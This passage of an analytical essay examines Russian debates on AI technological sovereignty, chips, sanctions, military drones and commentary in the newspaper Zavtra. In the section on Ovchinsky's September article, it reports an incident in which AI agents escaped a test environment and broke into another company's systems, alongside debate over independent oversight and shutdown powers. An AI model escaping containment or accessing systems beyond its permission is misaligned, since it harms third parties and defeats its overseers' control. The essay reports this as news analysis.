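Readers can still reasonably infer that if the Pentagon is recruiting hundreds of programmers, Russia presumably needs to recruit some too, and that if Beijing gives start-ups free computing power, Moscow might do the same. Ovchinsky states neither conclusion. The same material also supports conclusions that a patriotic newspaper might like less. In the September article on AGI, an American congressman wants a law that would force AI companies to report their failures. A Russian reader could want the same rule for Yandex, the country's largest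 internet company, or for the state-controlled bank Sber.

### Who asks for technological sovereignty

Officials and academics make the explicit demands. Aleshin (2026) reported in *Орешкин рассказал, что означает технологический суверенитет* that Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, defined technological sovereignty at a meeting of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. Oreshkin said it meant that a country could run its own critical infrastructure, protect its citizens' data and choose its partners without outsiders dictating to it, and that it did not mean self-isolation.

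Timur Sadykov, who heads an AI laboratory at Plekhanov University in Moscow, was blunter in June, calling sovereignty "the only right path" in Govorit Moskva's *Эксперт призвал стремиться к технологическому суверенитету России* (2026). He expects the pioneers of AI to gain a colossal advantage, including on the battlefield, and doubts that other countries want to reach agreements with Russia. In October, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin tied Russia's digital sovereignty and competitiveness to home-grown AI, according to Vedomosti's *Мишустин назвал создание технологий ИИ вопросом суверенитета* (2026). The demand for sovereignty is therefore government policy, and Zavtra's readers would also hear it on the evening news.

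The nearest thing to an itemised list is what Putin proposed at an AI conference on 26 November 2026:

- **Strategy:** he wants to update the national AI strategy, which now runs to 2030, so that it covers the years to 2036 (Shilova (2026), in *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»*).
- **Models:** Russia will keep betting on "sovereign" foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products (RT's *Путин: Россия продолжит делать ставку на развитие суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026)).
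- **Data:** public bodies and research institutes should digitise more material for training those models (Kommersant's *Путин призвал расширить цифровизацию данных* (2026)).
- **Computing:** builders should put up data centres faster, one of the day's headlines beside Никитина (2026), in *Развитие искусственного интеллекта в России в 2026 году*.

Technological sovereignty usually means that a state can build and run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. Oreshkin's version is easier to satisfy, because a country can control its infrastructure and still import everything in it. Alexander Safonov, a professor at the government's Financial University, made this difference explicit when a bill defining "sovereign" and "national" AI was on its way to the upper house of parliament. In Mulko's *Эксперт объяснил важность суверенного искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he says all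 the computing power behind a model should be on Russian territory, so that nobody can switch it off, and that the choice of chips is not the problem.

By September Russia had a new AI law. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes it as putting domestic models under state control, and says Moscow now hopes to export the arrangement. State control of the models does not show whether Russia can make the hardware they run on.

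### What Russia has

Oreshkin claimed in September that Russia was among the top three countries for AI sovereignty (Prime, *Россия входит в тройку лидеров по суверенности ИИ*, 2026). Other Russian specialists make more modest claims. Anna Sytnik, a political scientist who advises on relations with the BRICS countries, said two weeks later that Russia had only a "partial" technological ecosystem of its own, closer to China's than to America's (Govorit Moskva, *Эксперт отметила стремление России к «технологическому суверенитету»*, 2026). Ilyinsky (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект как новая геополитика*, treats the contest between the United States and China as the one that will shape the digital landscape, and studies Russia alongside India and Brazil, which seems a fairer grouping than Oreshkin's.

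Russia has working models, including Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat, and the Yandex browser with its Alice assistant has 71 million monthly users, according to the Chinese site ifeng's *消失的大国* (2026) ("The Vanished Power"). But the same commentary dates the country's best supercomputers to before the main sanctions. They run on Nvidia and AMD processors, and the strongest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has dropped out of the world's top hundred. The commentary is a secondary source and uses metaphor freely, for example comparing Russia to a youth academy whose best players spend their prime at foreign clubs.

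There is little doubt that Russia is short of people and chips, though. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the industry was already struggling to find chips and electricity when Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres in October. Those sites held roughly 11% of the country's data-centre capacity. Yandex restored most of the affected cloud data but permanently lost about 3%, and full repairs may take six months.

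These strikes are a serious problem for Safonov's test. He wanted the computers on Russian soil so that foreigners could not turn them off, but Ukraine then turned them off for a while with drones. Hosting a model in Russia protects it against a supplier who cancels a contract, but not in a war with a neighbour that has long-range drones, such as Russia's current war with Ukraine.

### Military AI without sovereignty

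The title of Katarzyna Zysk's 2023 study of Russian defence AI, *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, still fits the industry, but the war has changed what Russia can field. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked its final target. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone had no connection to its original operator and chose targets on its own.

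It was guided by a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that Russia is not supposed to be able to buy, according to Meduza's podcast *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026). In it, Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, explains how Russian weapons developers get Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions. She thinks the "killer robot" label misses what matters about the strike. She also thinks Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat because of that. She discusses America's Maven and Svod, a Russian system that helps commanders make decisions.

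For *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, the Ukrainian group Kontur studied 106 Russian AI companies and found that the main uses of AI in drone development were navigation without GPS and the recognition of people and vehicles. The companies depend on imported semiconductors, and most are not under sanctions. Kontur has an obvious interest in arguing for more sanctions, but its findings about chips agree with Nadibaidze's and with the evidence from the Zaporizhzhia drone.

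This complicates the sovereignty argument in two ways. Russia has built a dangerous weapon without making the key component, so military AI does not require sovereignty. A small computer in a drone is also much easier to smuggle than the tens of thousands of processors needed to train a leading model. An official who wanted better drones by next spring would spend money on procurement networks and engineers. A domestic chip industry would take far longer to build, and the case for it depends on what happens if the smuggling stops.

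### Karelov and "AI nationalism"

In the late 2010s, the technologist Sergei Karelov made a broader case for worrying about dependence. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, he starts from technological inequality, writing that the most advanced states have been the most successful, have gained military superiority and have begun to impose their will on the less developed. "AI nationalism" usually means that governments treat AI as a national asset and try to keep ahead of rivals, while nationalisation would bring it under state control at home. Russia's new law has gone some way towards fulfilling the forecast in Karelov's title.

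His premise is more even-handed than the Zavtra articles because it applies to any advanced state. If technological leaders impose their will on others, a Russia that relies on Chinese technology has reason to fear China as well. Safonov advises Russian developers who use open-source code to prefer code from friendly countries, which in practice probably means China. An open model is fairly safe to borrow, since the company that made it cannot take back a downloaded copy. But a Chinese company can decline to release its next model, and then Russia would be behind again. Ovchinsky writes a good deal about American dominance in his articles on China, but nothing comparable about this risk.

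### What Ovchinsky adds to the American critics

Russian conservative patriots tend to see world politics as a rivalry between civilisations, to distrust Western elites and to expect the state to direct development. Distrust of Western elites is the easiest of these views to find in Ovchinsky's articles, though Americans wrote most of the passages that express it.

The October article is the clearest case. Kinstler criticizes Zuckerberg, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to slow AI down for another year or two. A reader of Zavtra will answer no to the subtitle's question of whether Silicon Valley can have the future, and may well assume that the state should have it instead.

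Kinstler herself answers differently, citing the British philosopher Jonathan White, who calls an open future a "democratic resource". On this view, abolitionists could fight slavery because they could imagine a world without it. She also cites the political scientist Dan Edelstein on the French Revolution, after which every side claimed privileged knowledge of the future. Some people became so sure an ideal world was near that they accepted suspending democracy to reach it. This argument against any authority that claims to own the future applies to a government with a strategy to 2036 about as well as it does to Meta.

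Ovchinsky left all of this in, including a passage that describes the Soviet collapse as a brief moment of radical possibility in which millions of people gained a new kind of freedom. That is an odd thing to find in Prokhanov's newspaper, and someone trying to turn the essay into patriotic commentary would have cut it. Ovchinsky mainly adds the question in the subtitle, and the newspaper provides the readers.

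Ovchinsky does more in the September article, where he combines two American reports. The first half, from the Washington Post, covers OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI. It is followed by a question in bold: how will OpenAI control its AGI? The second half, from the New York Times, covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The two reports appeared on the same day, but by joining them with that question, Ovchinsky makes an argument found in neither, that a company claiming to have built human-level AI cannot supervise the AI it already has.

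The argument is fair. In the first half, Brockman says the American government assessed the new model under a White House scheme and asked for no changes. In the second, the outside investigators could work only on terms that OpenAI set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says a corner shop has to meet safety rules before it can sell him a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run thousands of agents without a licence. The American state looks absent compared with the Chinese state in Ovchinsky's article later that month, where officials steer the technology at every stage.

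But the Americans in the article want Congress to make incident reports compulsory and to create independent oversight with the power to shut down dangerous models. Independent oversight differs from the state control in Russia's new law, under which the government that wants the technology also supervises it. Ovchinsky does not discuss this difference. One translated sentence calls the incident a "stumbling block" for AI regulation, although the congressman quoted just below it thinks the incident could speed up legislation.

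### Zelentsov, Bagdasaryan and Gromov

Other contributors to Zavtra state more of their own views. Dmitry Zelentsov's *Автомат Калашникова завтрашнего дня* ("The Kalashnikov of Tomorrow"), posted in October 2026, is about AI as a weapon. He too relies on Western authors, but he draws his own conclusion from them, that the United States has already started an AI arms race. His evidence includes a 2014 American strategy that funded AI and robots to preserve military superiority, and an AI budget that grew from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was only about 0.2% of American defence spending.

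Zelentsov takes his title from a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons would be easy and fairly cheap to develop and would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow. He also quotes Mark Esper, then the American army secretary, who told Congress in 2019 that whoever mastered AI first would dominate the battlefield for many years. These predictions conflict, because a weapon as widely available as the Kalashnikov doesn't give any one country dominance. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which uses a commercial computer, seems closer to the researchers' forecast than to Esper's, and the researchers' forecast is the more reassuring one for a country short of chips.

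Ovchinsky is better on military command. He cites the British scholar Kenneth Payne, who expects AI to remove fear and compassion from military decisions. He also cites James Johnson, who expects commanders in a crisis to trust AI most when they are least sure themselves, until AI agents effectively become participants in strategy. Johnson's concern applies to systems like Agent Network and is sharper than anything Ovchinsky adds himself.

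Bagdasaryan describes an explicit clash of civilisations, which Ovchinsky's articles mostly lack. He sets Soviet humanism and the Christian belief that each person has a soul against Silicon Valley, which he says has declared the human project finished in its manifestos. He thinks the term "artificial intelligence" encourages people to turn themselves into machines, and he would prefer "generative information technologies". He says Stalin's USSR never persecuted cybernetics and only resisted the comparison between mind and machine. The state did fund computers, but this account is too kind, since a standard Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1954 called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience.

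He cites the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in support, who argued from 1972 that human thought cannot be reduced to rules. Dreyfus was writing about programs with hand-written rules, and today's models learn from examples, so his argument is somewhat weaker now. It also has little bearing on war, because a drone can find a lorry without thinking as a human does.

Bagdasaryan's practical concern is education. He points to falling results in PISA, the international school tests, and to teenagers who ask chatbots for multiplication tables. He regrets that schools have abandoned Soviet teaching methods meant to form creative people. He also trusts authority less than the patriotic label suggests. He says that creative people are inconvenient for the present system of management, and that under such conditions technology serves mainly to extend control.

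Vasily Gromov, a mathematician at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, makes the most concrete proposal in these Zavtra pieces. In Goncharov's *Языковые модели* (2026) ("Language Models"), he asks for compulsory labels on machine-written text, because a chatbot's answer looks neutral but carries cultural assumptions and political leanings. The labels would show that a machine had written the text, but not whose ideology was in it. Two weeks later the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state should build into AI the ideology it wants to promote, according to Vedomosti's *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать* (2026).
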